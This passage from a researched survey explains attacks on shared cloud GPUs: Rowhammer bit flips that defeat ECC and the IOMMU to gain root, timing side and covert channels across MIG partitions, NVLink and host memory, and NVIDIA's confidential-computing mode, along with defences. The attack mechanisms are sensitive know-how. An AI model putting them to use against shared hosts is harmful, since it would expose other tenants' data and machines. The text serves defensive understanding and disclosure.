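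With the IOMMU on, the GPU can reach only the parts of main memory that the driver has opened to it. GPUBreach gets past this restriction by attacking the driver through those same parts. The driver and the GPU exchange messages in shared memory, and the driver is designed on the assumption that only the GPU's trusted firmware writes the GPU's messages. A hijacked GPU can put a false length in a message. The driver uses that length without checking it, copies too much data, and overwrites some of its own pointers, which lets the attacker write to kernel memory and become root. Lin, Yan and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver used values from the GPU without checking them.

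The IOMMU works as designed in this attack. It blocks access to forbidden addresses but can't verify that a message at a permitted address is trustworthy, so the fix is for the driver to check everything it receives from the GPU. The researchers confirmed the driver flaws on versions from 545 to 580, and on two other GPU models by simulating the bit flips. Their attack assumes the attacker has learned some kernel addresses through a separate side channel, which they consider realistic given earlier work.

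| Attack | Error correction | GPU memory | Host, IOMMU off | Host, IOMMU on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDRHammer | Off | Full access | Full access to main memory | Not shown |
| GeForge | Off | Full access | Root | Not shown |
| GPUBreach | Off | Full access | Root | Root |
| GPUThor, triple flip | On | Full access | Root | Root |
| GPUThor, double flip | On | Full access for about 10 milliseconds | Root | Not shown |

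Whether an attacker who gains "root on the host" can reach other tenants depends on how the provider has divided the server. With containers, root exposes every tenant. With passthrough, the attack targets the driver inside the attacker's own virtual machine, where the attacker probably already has root, and the IOMMU confines the GPU to that virtual machine's memory. None of these papers demonstrates an escape from a virtual machine, and GPUBreach names workstations and shared containers as its main targets.

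The attack also doesn't work on time-sliced vGPUs at present, because they lack a memory-management feature it needs. The paper lists MIG and confidential mode as unknown. MIG's separate memory controllers should make it hard to hammer a neighbour's rows directly, but a tenant might still corrupt their own page tables, and nobody has shown what would happen then.

### Why error correction was supposed to help

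NVIDIA's main defence against this has been error-correcting code (ECC) memory. ECC stores the data with extra check bits, calculated so that only certain combinations of data and check bits are valid. In the usual scheme, any two valid combinations differ in at least four bits.

This spacing determines what the hardware can do about an error:

- After one flip, the stored bits are one step from the correct combination and at least three steps from any other. The hardware can find the wrong bit and flip it back.
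- After two flips, the bits may be equally close to several valid combinations. The hardware knows that something is wrong but not what, so it reports an uncorrectable error.
- After three flips, the bits may be only one step from a valid combination, but it is the wrong one. The hardware sees what looks like a single error, "corrects" a fourth bit, and passes on false data without any alarm.

The last case is the most dangerous. ECC was designed for random faults, which are extremely unlikely to flip three bits in the same few bytes. An attacker who can cause thousands of flips makes this more likely.

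NVIDIA has not published the details of its error-correcting code. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) inferred in *GPUThor*, from the errors they provoked, that one byte of check bits protects every 16 bytes of data. A textbook code with the properties above would need nine check bits for that much data rather than eight, so the real scheme probably differs somewhat from their description. However, they observed all three outcomes on a real card.

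### How GPUThor defeats it

Before August 2026, GPU attacks produced too few bit flips for two or three to land close together. Earlier attackers had spent most of their activations on decoys. Accessing the target row more often didn't help, because the GPU merges repeated requests for the same row into one activation. GPUThor spreads the requests across different groups of threads to prevent this. It also shows that the chips' built-in defence triggers far less often than other researchers had assumed. Together, these discoveries made it possible to activate the target row 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer had.

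The number of flips rose much more steeply than that:

| Card | GPUHammer, flips in four banks | GPUThor, flips in four banks | GPUThor, flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | About 73,000 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | About 75,000 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | About 378,000 |
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | About 114,000 |

These results come from runs with ECC off. The highest rate is close to the 550,000 flips per gigabyte that the best attacks achieve on DDR4 main memory. With that many flips, an attacker can find a usable one quickly. On the A6000, finding and exploiting one took 21.9 hours with GPUHammer's method and 1.1 minutes with GPUThor's.

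More importantly, some flips now fell within the same 16 bytes. The four cards had 387 double flips and two triple flips, with 306 of the doubles and both triples on the A5000.

Lin, Qu and colleagues then turned ECC on, but only on the A6000 in their own laboratory, because the cloud provider that rented them the other three cards didn't offer the option. Hammering four banks of the A6000 caused 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption. In the silent case, three bits flipped and, as the theory predicts, the hardware flipped a fourth and reported a corrected error.

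Double flips can do more than cause disruption, even though the hardware detects them. The driver takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the programs running on the GPU, and they can keep using the corrupted data until then. If that data is a page-table entry, the attacker briefly controls GPU memory. The rest of the attack takes less than one millisecond, so it can finish before the driver stops the programs. Of the 94 uncorrectable errors, 26 were in positions suitable for the attack.

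As another defence, the GPU permanently replaces a row with a spare after an uncorrectable error, so an attacker who triggers a double flip while searching loses that row. The researchers avoided this by locating the flips individually, without triggering them together. The search took about four days, and the attack itself then took less than two minutes.

An attacker who only wants to disrupt service has an easier job. On the tested A6000, GPUThor caused about one uncorrectable error per hour, and each error stops every program on the card until someone resets the card. If a cloud provider takes about 20 minutes to recover each time, the machine is unavailable 22.7% of the time. After 18 hours of hammering, the card had used up a memory bank's spare rows and marked itself as eligible for replacement under NVIDIA's returns policy.

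### Did GPUThor obtain a root shell with ECC on?

GPUThor obtained root with error correction (ECC) on, but only on one card. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported that the attack produced a root shell on all four models with ECC on. The paper doesn't support this, because ECC was off in every test on the A4000, A4500 and A5000. It is reasonable to expect the A5000 to be vulnerable too, since it had the most cases of multiple bit flips, but the researchers didn't have the chance to test it with ECC on.

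On the A6000, the double-flip route to root works only with the IOMMU off, because 10 milliseconds is too short for GPUBreach's attack on the driver. The triple-flip route leaves the GPU running normally, so that attack has time to succeed with the IOMMU on. The evidence is a single triple flip, which is enough to prove that ECC and the IOMMU together don't stop the attack, but not to estimate how many cards have a suitable flip. The researchers hammered only four of the A6000's 384 banks with ECC on, so a longer search would probably find more suitable flips.

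Both versions also assume that the attacker is the GPU's only user. The attacker has to predict where a corrupted entry will point, which is easier when no other tenant is allocating memory. The result therefore shows that an unprivileged user can take over a machine, which is serious on any shared workstation or container host. No one has yet demonstrated a takeover with ECC on while another tenant is using the same GPU.

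### Workstation cards and data-centre GPUs

All the bit flips in these GPU experiments occurred in GDDR6 memory on NVIDIA Ampere cards (the A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 and RTX 3060). Cloud providers rent out such cards, usually as a cheaper option for smaller models. Large language models mostly run on GPUs like the A100 and H100, which use HBM, memory built from stacks of chips beside the processor.

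No paper here reports a bit flip on a GPU with HBM. GPUThor tested one such GPU, the A30, and found none. It also found none on the A10, L4 and L40, which are data-centre cards without HBM, or on several cards of the newer Ada generation. These tests were limited because they hammered only one gigabyte of memory on each card, used patterns developed for a different kind of chip, and did not include the A100 or H100.

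HBM may not be immune to Rowhammer. Hu and colleagues cite earlier laboratory work that produced Rowhammer flips in HBM2 chips, though there is no known way to cause them from a program on a GPU, past whatever defences the GPU and its memory have. GPUHammer's eight flips looked like a minor problem in 2025, but a year later the same card produced tens of thousands. However, the newer HBM3 and GDDR7 include error correction inside the memory chips, and the A100 and later server GPUs can often confine an uncorrectable error to the program that caused it. Confining errors this way would limit GPUThor's denial-of-service attack but not a silent triple flip.

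A flaw in the container toolkit or driver is a present risk to tenants on an H100 and to tenants who share an A6000 through containers. GPU Rowhammer is a present risk to the A6000 tenants and a plausible future risk to the H100 tenants.

### What NVIDIA advises, and what it costs

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised customers to make sure system-level ECC was on. The advice covered workstation and data-centre GPUs from Volta to Blackwell, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. ECC would have blocked GPUHammer, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach as demonstrated, because each relied on single-bit flips.

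Many owners leave ECC off on GDDR6 cards because it reduces usable memory and speed. The check bits occupy 6.25% of memory, which is 3 of the A6000's 48 gigabytes, and Lin, Qu and Saileshwar measured a slowdown of up to 10% when running machine-learning models on that card. Tenants often can't make this choice themselves. The GPUBreach team found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 or A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

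NVIDIA issued a new notice in August 2026 in response to GPUThor. OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access*, a summary of a news report, lists NVIDIA's recommendations as ECC, the IOMMU, monitoring of memory errors, and limits on untrusted workloads. ECC and the IOMMU are still worth having because together they rule out every attack in the comparison above except the triple flip, and an attack that would otherwise take a minute takes days of preparation.

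Monitoring should catch a careless attacker, because thousands of corrected errors in a few hours are abnormal, but it is less reliable against a careful one. Lin, Qu and colleagues found that the GPU's count of corrected errors largely stops rising after a few thousand, and a silent triple flip doesn't cause the GPU to retire a row, so an administrator who watches only for retired rows would miss it.

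Limiting untrusted workloads is the most effective of the four measures, but it is hard to do while renting GPUs to strangers. In practice, it means giving each tenant a whole card in a separate virtual machine, or at least not letting tenants who don't trust each other share a GDDR6 card. Better fixes would have to come from NVIDIA and the memory makers. The driver could keep page tables in memory that never borders users' rows, which would block the known attacks on existing cards. Future memory could count every row's activations, so that decoys could no longer hide the row being hammered.

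## What can a tenant learn about its neighbours by timing shared hardware?

A tenant that times shared hardware can learn when a neighbour is active and often which model the neighbour runs. In some conditions the tenant can also estimate how long the model's answers are, or tell whether the model refused a request. The tenant needs no software bug, special privileges or access to the neighbour's data. These attacks rely on contention, which occurs when two tenants need the same component at once and one has to wait.

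Suppose two tenants' GPUs read main memory through the same memory controller. If one tenant's reads slow from their usual 850 nanoseconds to 1,200, someone else is probably using the controller. A tenant who repeats the measurement thousands of times gets a record of the neighbour's activity.

A cache has room for only a few entries, so a new entry pushes out an old one. The attacker fills part of the shared cache with its own entries, waits, and then times how long it takes to use them again. A slow access means that the victim pushed that entry out. This technique, called Prime+Probe, can also reveal which part of the cache the victim used.

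The same delay can serve as a side channel, or as a covert channel if a program on the victim's side, such as a Trojan hidden in a machine-learning library, causes it on purpose. Researchers often measure the covert channel first because they know which bits the sender transmitted and can count the errors. The speeds they report for it are best cases, since an ordinary victim doesn't help the attacker.

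### The address cache that MIG leaves undivided

NVIDIA designed MIG to prevent contention inside a GPU by giving each partition its own route to memory. However, Zhang, Allen and colleagues found in *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (2023) that the partitions still share a component on that route.

Reading page tables is slow, so the GPU keeps recent address translations in translation lookaside buffers (TLBs), small caches arranged in three levels. On the A30 and A100, each partition has its own first- and second-level TLBs, but all partitions share the third level. NVIDIA's list of the parts that MIG divides doesn't include TLBs.

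A memory access took less than 850 clock cycles if any TLB held the translation, and almost always more than 1,250 if none did. The receiver uses two groups of 11 memory pages, chosen so that each group's translations compete for space in a different half of the third-level TLB. The sender transmits a 0 by accessing pages that push the receiver's translations out of the first half, and a 1 by doing the same to the second half. The receiver keeps reading both groups and notes which has become slow.

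The researchers tried this on Puzl Cloud, a commercial service that rented out MIG partitions, using several of their own accounts on one A100. The channel carried 31 kbit/s with 0.23% of bits wrong. When the sender's partition was also training an image-recognition model, the channel still carried 25 kbit/s with 0.47% of bits wrong.

The third-level TLB makes a good, noise-free covert channel because ordinary programs hardly use it. The second-level TLBs cover 64 gigabytes of memory, more than any partition on these GPUs has, so a program rarely needs the third level once it has started. This also leaves a spy with little to observe. The main exception is start-up, when machine-learning frameworks load models and data in recognisable patterns. A classifier trained on 100 recordings of each of six frameworks always identified which one a neighbour was using. Knowing the framework reveals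 little by itself, but it may help an attacker guess which container image the neighbour runs and look for known bugs in it.

Zhang and colleagues reported the flaw to NVIDIA in October 2022. NVIDIA opened a ticket, but the researchers had heard nothing more by the time they published.

### Other leaks between MIG partitions

Partitions share other components besides the TLB. *Veiled Pathways* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines the parts of a GPU outside its computing units. It reports leaks through changes in the memory's clock frequency and through the engines that encode and decode video and process JPEG images. These leaks work between programs that share a GPU through MPS, which is already a poor choice for tenants who don't trust each other. But the paper also re-examines how GPUs share PCIe bandwidth and demonstrates covert and side channels that cross MIG partitions.

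In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026) tested the second generation of MIG, which the H100 introduced. They confirmed that a program in one partition can't push data out of another partition's L2 cache. But when one partition issues memory barriers, which force memory operations to happen in a particular order, a certain type of load instruction runs more slowly in the others.

AI programs rarely issue barriers directly, but launching a kernel (a function that runs on the GPU) also triggers them. A language model launches kernels constantly, in a pattern that depends on the model. An attacker can use this pattern to identify the model and to tell when it is processing the prompt and when it is writing the answer. The attacker can then estimate the number of input and output tokens from the length of each phase. This attack is more useful for spying than the TLB attack because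 the victim produces a signal for as long as it works.

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA in June 2025, and NVIDIA allowed them to publish from October. They could not test MIG together with confidential mode because NVIDIA had not released a driver for the combination. They also warned AMD, whose MI300X has a similar partitioning feature, but had no AMD GPU to test.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite evidence that giving each tenant a virtual GPU (vGPU) with its own copy of the driver may not stop such leaks. MIGraine, an attack by Di Santi, Di Dio and Giuffrida, uses contention in the handling of page faults, which occur when a program accesses a memory page that isn't currently mapped. The attack works across MIG partitions even if the provider has set them up as separate vGPUs.

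### The shared counters on Grace Hopper

PAGE404, the October 2026 attack by Nazaraliyev and colleagues, uses the GH200's page migration. The GPU in this module can read the Arm processor's memory directly, but its own memory is faster, so the system moves frequently used pages to GPU memory. To find these pages, the GPU counts its accesses to each 2-megabyte region of the processor's memory. When a count reaches 256, the GPU notifies the driver, which moves the 64-kilobyte page that the program accessed last.

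The GPU has only 256 of these counters, in eight sets of 32, and all MIG partitions share them. If programs use more regions than a set has counters for, the GPU reassigns a counter and loses its old count. Two programs in different partitions can use this to send a bit:

1. The receiver accesses one of its pages slightly fewer than 256 times, then pauses.
2. To send a 1, the sender accesses enough regions to take over every counter in that set. To send a 0, it does nothing.
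3. The receiver makes the remaining accesses.
4. If the page moves to GPU memory, the count survived and the bit is 0. If the page stays where it was, the sender wiped the count and the bit is 1.

The receiver detects that a page has moved because reading it becomes faster. Across MIG partitions, the channel carried 8,500 bit/s with an error rate of 1.5%. Using two sets of counters at once raised the speed to 15,500 bit/s and the error rate to about 5%.

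The same attack has a second signal, the time the driver takes to move a page. Containers on a GH200 share one driver, so a neighbour who launches a program or allocates memory delays the attacker's page moves. As a covert channel, this signal was about as fast as the first, at 8,100 bit/s, but it worked in only about half of the runs. It is more useful for spying because the victim doesn't have to use the counters. A classifier was up to 94% accurate at identifying which of 20 language models a neighbour was running, and 89% accurate at distinguishing 25 processor benchmarks, even though those benchmarks didn't use the GPU. When the researchers trained a model classifier on one provider's GH200 and tested it on another's, accuracy fell to 72%, still far above the 5% expected from guessing.

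Nazaraliyev and colleagues also estimated how many tokens a model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. The estimate covers the prompt and the answer together, although their abstract describes it as the length of the prompt. It mostly reflects the answer, since the prompts in the test had 8 to 18 tokens and the answers had 9 to 128. The conditions were easy, with one small model (Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters), 20 prompts and one request at a time. The attacker found the end of each answer from the burst of activity as the victim's program shut down. A production server normally keeps running between requests, so an attacker there would probably need a different marker.

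### NVIDIA's reply

NVIDIA acknowledged the PAGE404 findings but does not consider them a security issue. It argued that the leakage is coarse-grained and that tenants who don't trust each other don't share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that the attack doesn't require a shared NVLink connection. They add that on machines with several GH200 modules, tenants could still delay each other through the driver without sharing a physical link.

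This deals with NVIDIA's second reason but not its first. The leaks the researchers demonstrated are indeed coarse. They identify a program or estimate a length but don't recover text. A finer attack may be possible because the counters keep their values after a program exits, as long as another program keeps the GPU in use. The researchers think an attacker could use this to count a victim's accesses to a region to within 5%, but they leave that attack to future work.

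Whether coarse leakage counts as a security flaw depends on what the customer was promised. NVIDIA advertises MIG partitions as having isolated paths through the entire memory system. A customer who relied on that description would reasonably be surprised that a neighbour could identify their model.

### Timing another GPU over NVLink

Giving each tenant a whole GPU removes contention inside the chip, but the GPUs may still share NVLink. Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2022), in *Spy in the GPU-box*, demonstrated the first such attack between GPUs. They used a DGX-1, an NVIDIA server with eight P100 GPUs, where a program running on one GPU can allocate memory on another and read it over NVLink. The GPU that holds the memory caches the data in its own L2 cache, so an attacker on a different GPU can fill the victim GPU's L2 cache and use Prime+Probe on it.

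Their covert channel carried 3.95 megabytes per second with 1.3% errors, about 450 times the rate of the next fastest channel in this section. Used as a side channel, it revealed which program the victim was running and how many neurons a small neural network had in its hidden layer. But the attacker must be able to allocate memory on the victim's GPU, and in NVIDIA's shared NVSwitch model, the switches block access to GPUs outside a tenant's partition. The attack therefore threatens users who share a machine without such partitions, such as colleagues on a university server.

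An attacker can also time the link itself rather than the remote cache. In an early version of this attack, *Beyond the Bridge* (Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues, 2024) timed copies of 256 bytes between two V100s. A copy took about 28,000 clock cycles when the sender was idle and 68,000 when it was moving data, and the sender could use this difference to transmit 45.5 kbit/s. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) reached 70.6 kbit/s with 4.8% errors, using much smaller transfers by the sender. It also distinguished 18 scientific and deep-learning programs by timing alone. The F1 score, an accuracy measure that penalises both missed and false identifications, was 97% on Google Cloud when the victim used two GPUs and 73% when it used eight.

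Both the 70.6 kbit/s channel and this identification attack ran inside a single virtual machine. NVBleed also reports a leak between virtual machines on Google Cloud, where the researchers rented one instance with four V100s and created two virtual machines inside it, each with two GPUs. The virtual machines had no access to each other's GPUs, so the spy could not time the victim's traffic. Instead, it read its own GPU's NVLink performance counters, whose values changed with the traffic between the victim's two GPUs. The spy identified which of 50 cartoon characters the victim was rendering with an F1 score of 89%.

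A cloud tenant can get around the 2019 NVIDIA driver patch that lets administrators restrict access to such counters, because the tenant administers their own virtual machine and can install an older driver. The researchers set up both virtual machines themselves, so the experiment doesn't prove that one Google customer can spy on another. They didn't test servers with NVSwitch, which the A100 and later GPUs use, and left that for future work.

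### Two GPUs behind one memory controller

Tenants with separate GPUs and no NVLink between them may still share main memory. In the earlier example of a four-tenant server, B had a whole GPU but shared memory controllers with C and D. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, November 2026) investigates how much a tenant in B's position could learn.

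The attacker's GPU repeatedly reads its own buffer in main memory and times each read. When the victim's GPU writes to main memory, those reads compete with the victim's writes and with requests from the IOMMU, which looks up the victim's addresses in tables that are also in main memory.

The attacker's delay seems to depend more on the victim's address lookups than on how much data the victim moves. A victim writing 4 gigabytes per second barely affected the attacker's read times when it reused a small area of memory, but added about 80 nanoseconds to each read when it spread the same traffic over a large area. This fits how an IOMMU works, since it caches only recent translations and has to consult its tables more often when a device uses many different pages. The effect levelled off once the victim used more than about 24 megabytes.

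To test this explanation, Song and colleagues turned the IOMMU off and on again. They used a score called the AUC, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, to measure how well the attacker's read times distinguished a busy victim from an idle one. The score was between 0.87 and 1.00 with the IOMMU on, fell to 0.57 with it off, and returned to 1.00 when they turned it back on. The two GPUs had separate IOMMUs, so they weren't competing for the same translation cache. Contention from table lookups is the most likely remaining explanation, but turning off the IOMMU also changes other parts of the path to memory, and the researchers couldn't observe the lookups directly. They could run this test on only one of their three machines.

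Another experiment traced the contention more firmly to the memory controller. On a server with two processors, the attacker's reads normally took 845 nanoseconds. They took 336 nanoseconds longer when the victim used the same memory controller, but only 0.3 nanoseconds longer when the victim used the other processor's controller.

Shared memory is a slow covert channel. Song and colleagues sent 512 bits at 20 bit/s without an error, and later runs at that speed had error rates of 1% to 2%. At 100 bit/s the error rate rose to about 9%, because the receiver could take only about three readings per bit.

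### What memory delays reveal about a language model

This channel can nonetheless indicate how long the answers from a neighbour's language model are. In the successful attacks, the victims kept part of the model in main memory, a practice called CPU offloading. Such a model writes to main memory steadily while it generates an answer, so longer answers cause longer delays, which the attacker measures.

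After calibrating the attack on one run of the victim, the researchers predicted output lengths in a new run with a rank correlation of 0.99. A correlation of 1 would mean that the attacker had ranked every answer correctly from shortest to longest, but not necessarily that they knew the exact lengths. Results were similar for five models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. In these controlled tests, the researchers set the output lengths. When a model's output could end naturally, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80.

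These correlations also leave out the runs in which the attack failed. The attacker has to work out where one request ends and the next begins, and this failed in three of nine fresh victim processes running the three larger models. It also failed when requests were a second or less apart. When the victim handled two requests at a time, the attacker's software counted 60 requests as two. A busy server would therefore hide individual answers fairly well.

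The attacker can sometimes infer refusals too, because many models refuse in a sentence or two but answer at length. Song and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on refusals and on ordinary answers, so guessing would score 0.5. The results depended heavily on the model:

| Victim model | Refusal detection |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.955 in one process, with 44 prompts |
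| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 0.65 and 0.82 in two processes; failed in a third |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Chance in one process; failed in two |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | No signal, because it answered most forbidden requests at full length |

The figure of 0.955 is thus a best case. This leak is still more troubling than the others, because a stranger who never sends the model a request can learn that someone probably asked it for something it wasn't supposed to provide.

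The attack failed against a more typical production server. This server ran vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, with LMCache, which moves the key-value cache to main memory. The score for detecting any activity stayed between 0.495 and 0.497, even with 48 requests in progress. The server wrote to memory in bursts of about 16 milliseconds with long gaps between them, and Song and colleagues estimate that the victim has to average at least 2 gigabytes per second to be detectable. They tested this server on a different machine from the successful attacks, so the bursts are a plausible but unproven explanation for the failure.

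For now, the people most at risk are probably those who offload part of a model to main memory and serve one request at a time. The researchers demonstrated the channel between processes, containers and user accounts, but not between virtual machines.

### Could a neighbour steal a key or a model this way?

The time needed to send a secret is its size in bits divided by the channel's speed. An encryption key typically has 256 bits, while a terabyte of weights has 8 trillion. The table also includes the 14 gigabytes of weights in a 7-billion-parameter model.

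| Channel | Speed | 256-bit key | 14 gigabytes | 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory | 20 bit/s | 12.8 seconds | 177 years | 12,700 years |
| GH200 counters | 8,500 bit/s | 0.03 seconds | 5 months | 30 years |
| NVLink timing | 70,000 bit/s | 0.004 seconds | 19 days | 3.6 years |

These times ignore errors. A 256-bit key would arrive with about four wrong bits at an error rate of 1.5%, and about 12 at 4.8%. The sender would have to add error correction or repeat the key several times, but the two faster channels would still send the key in well under a second.

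It is therefore easy to leak keys and nearly impossible to leak large models. Smaller models fall in between, since an attacker might be willing to wait 19 days. The remote-cache channel from *Spy in the GPU-box* is an exception because it runs at 3.95 megabytes per second, which could send 14 gigabytes in an hour or a terabyte in three days. However, it works only where tenants can allocate memory on each other's GPUs.

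The speeds in the table also require a cooperating program on the victim's side. If that program can read the weights, sending them over the network is usually easier, so a covert channel is mainly useful when the victim has blocked that route. The attacker might then prefer to leak the key that decrypts the weights on disk, which takes 12.8 seconds on the slowest channel. An attacker who can get a copy of the encrypted file some other way can use the key to decrypt the whole model.

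The attacker learns much less without a cooperating program. The delays depend on when and how much the victim uses memory, and hardly at all on the values of the weights. None of the studies in this section recovered weights, a key or the text of a prompt from a victim that wasn't cooperating.

### Which defences work?

The most thorough fix is to divide the shared component, for example by giving each MIG partition its own third-level TLB and access counters. Only NVIDIA can make this hardware change, and it won't help GPUs already in use, so providers have to rely on software and careful placement of tenants.

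For the TLB channel, Zhang and colleagues built a monitor that runs in a spare MIG partition. It checks the shared TLB for suspicious activity and, when it finds some, floods the TLB so that the receiver measures only slow accesses. This blocked the channel without slowing down another tenant's training job. But the provider has to give up a partition, the GPU uses more power, and the monitor does not address channels that use barriers, counters or page faults.

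Restricting the attacker's measuring tools is less effective. In *NVBleed*, a spy limited to one reading of the performance counters per second still achieved an F1 score above 40% on the 50 characters, where guessing would give 2%. Without the counters, a spy in the same virtual machine scored over 83% by timing alone. A provider could also make the clocks less precise, but honest programmers need accurate clocks, and an attacker can build a substitute.

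Separate memory controllers are the best defence against the main-memory channel, since they reduced the attacker's signal from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3. In the four-tenant example, this already protects A from the others as long as each tenant's data stays in the memory attached to their own processor, but it doesn't protect B from C and D. A server with two processors can separate tenants into only two groups this way, unless each processor's own controllers can also be separated. Song and colleagues haven't measured what this placement would cost a provider.

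They also tested a defence that the victim can use without the provider's help. The victim keeps writing to a fixed amount of memory, so that small and large workloads look the same. When the attacker retrained on the defended victim, extra writes to 64 megabytes reduced the attacker's accuracy from 0.96 to 0.70, and extra writes to 256 megabytes reduced it to 0.47, which is no better than chance. The extra writes use memory bandwidth, and the researchers haven't measured how much they slow a real server. The experiment tested hiding how much memory the victim used. To hide the length of an answer, the victim would presumably have to continue the extra writes after the answer ended.

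Turning off the IOMMU would also remove the signal, but it would create a greater risk, because a tenant who took control of a GPU could then read all of the host's memory. Song and colleagues found no usable signal when transfers went through a staging buffer. Confidential virtual machines often send their GPU traffic through such a buffer, so they may be less exposed to this channel, but nobody in these studies tested them.

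Each of these measures covers only some of the channels, but providers can combine them. Giving a tenant a whole GPU protects it from the leaks inside the chip, and NVLink partitions block the remote-cache attack. A tenant who needs to hide even the length of a model's answers from neighbours should rent the whole server.

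## How does a confidential virtual machine extend its protection to a GPU?

A GPU has to compute on unencrypted data, but the data reaches it over a PCIe link that the operator controls. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) therefore encrypts what it sends, and the GPU decrypts it inside a region of its own memory that the host can't read. This works only if the GPU runs genuine firmware, shares keys with the CVM, and blocks the routes a host normally uses to manage it.

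Disks and network cards are easier to protect than GPUs because they only store or deliver data, so the CVM can give them ciphertext. On an ordinary server, the host can read the GPU's memory directly, and anyone with physical access can record the PCIe traffic with an analyser, a common hardware-testing tool. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier attacks that reconstructed neural networks by snooping on memory and PCIe traffic.

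### From Graviton and HIX to the H100

Two research designs came first. Graviton (2018) changed the GPU's command processor, which receives work from the driver, and HIX (2019) changed the connection between the CPU and the GPU. Graviton was tested only in emulation because its designers couldn't modify NVIDIA's chips, and HIX did not protect against physical attacks on PCIe or GPU memory.

NVIDIA's GPUs already had a related feature for protecting films. They could keep decrypted video in a protected area of memory, and any engine that read from this area, except the display engine, could not write outside it. NVIDIA adapted this idea for the Ampere generation, but that version only kept data secret and did not hide code or detect tampering. The H100, from the next generation (Hopper), was the first to do all three, and NVIDIA opened its confidential mode to early users in July 2023.

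Much of NVIDIA's design is still secret. Gu, Valdez and co-authors at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed it from its patents, the open-source parts of its driver, and experiments on an H100 attached to an AMD CVM. Some of their account is inference, because they couldn't inspect the GPU's firmware.

### Starting the GPU with genuine firmware

The operator turns on confidential mode by changing a setting stored on the GPU. The change takes effect at the next reset, which also erases the GPU's memory. A hostile operator might leave the mode off or install altered firmware. The customer can detect that the mode is off through attestation, which a later section covers. Secure boot guards against altered firmware by having each component check NVIDIA's signature on the next one before running it.

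On an H100, the process involves three small processors inside the GPU:

1. Permanent code in the chip checks the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). On some boards, a separate security chip checks it too.
2. The NVIDIA driver in the CVM puts the firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP) in unprotected main memory. It sends the FSP the address, along with the signatures.
3. The FSP copies the first part of this firmware, checks its signature and starts it.
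4. That part copies the rest into GPU memory, checks it and starts the GSP, which manages the GPU from then on.
5. The GSP starts SEC2, a processor that handles much of the work specific to confidential mode.

The host can alter the firmware while it is in main memory, but the signature check then fails. The last step is less certain than the others. An NVIDIA engineer described this order on the company's developer forum, but outsiders can't observe the handover inside the GPU. NVIDIA's material is also inconsistent about whether the FSP or SEC2 switches on confidential mode. This makes no difference to security, since both are inside the part of the chip that the customer has to trust anyway.

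A valid signature proves that NVIDIA issued the firmware, but an old version with a known flaw has a valid signature too. The customer therefore also needs to check which version is running.

### Agreeing on keys

The CVM's driver and the GSP next agree on a shared secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, under the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) standard. Each side combines its own secret number with a value received from the other. Both arrive at the same result, but someone who records the whole exchange can't calculate it. The exchange alone wouldn't stop the host from posing as the GPU, so the GPU also has to prove its identity with a certificate.

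The driver and GPU derive all their other keys from this secret. Gu, Valdez and colleagues counted the keys for each engine, and their list adds up to 44 on an H100:

| Engine | Main tasks | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | Takes commands from the driver, reports memory faults | 6: two for commands and replies, two for memory transfers, two for fault reports |
| SEC2 | Checks signed commands, decrypts data, erases memory | 6: an encryption key and a signing key each for user programs, the kernel driver and memory erasure |
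| Eight copy engines | Move data between main memory and GPU memory | 32: four per engine, one for each direction in user mode and in kernel mode |

Separate keys limit the damage if one leaks. A user program's CUDA library receives only user-mode keys, so a bug there doesn't reveal the kernel driver's keys. Using a different key for each direction also prevents the host from returning a message to its sender as if it were a reply.

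The keys last until the CVM shuts down or the GPU resets, and the GPU doesn't allow a second key exchange without a reset. NVIDIA's driver normally shuts down the GPU session when no program is using it. In confidential mode this would destroy the keys, so customers have to run a small background program that keeps the driver loaded.

### Blocking the host's access

The processor accesses a PCIe device's registers (small storage locations for settings and status) and some of its memory through ranges of addresses. On an ordinary server, a host administrator can use these ranges to change the GPU's settings or read a tenant's data. Confidential mode turns on a firewall that hides most of the registers and blocks access to protected GPU memory.

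To measure the effect of confidential mode, Gu, Valdez and colleagues wrote a program that read the H100's entire 16-megabyte register range, four bytes at a time. In ordinary mode, about 333,000 of the roughly 4.2 million fields (7.94%) returned a value. In confidential mode, only 1,042 (0.02%) did, while 0.19% returned errors and 99.78% returned zero.

The firewall blocks nearly all of what the host could see, but the remaining 1,042 fields are hard to judge. NVIDIA keeps some registers open so the host can manage the card, and it has not published what most of them do. The scan also tested only reading, so it doesn't show which fields a hostile host could write to, which may matter more.

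The host has other ways to reach a GPU. Most servers have a management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use for remote repairs and firmware updates. According to NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), confidential mode limits this controller to basic information about the card's health. This mode also disables the GPU's hardware debugging port and performance counters, which could otherwise reveal what a program is doing.

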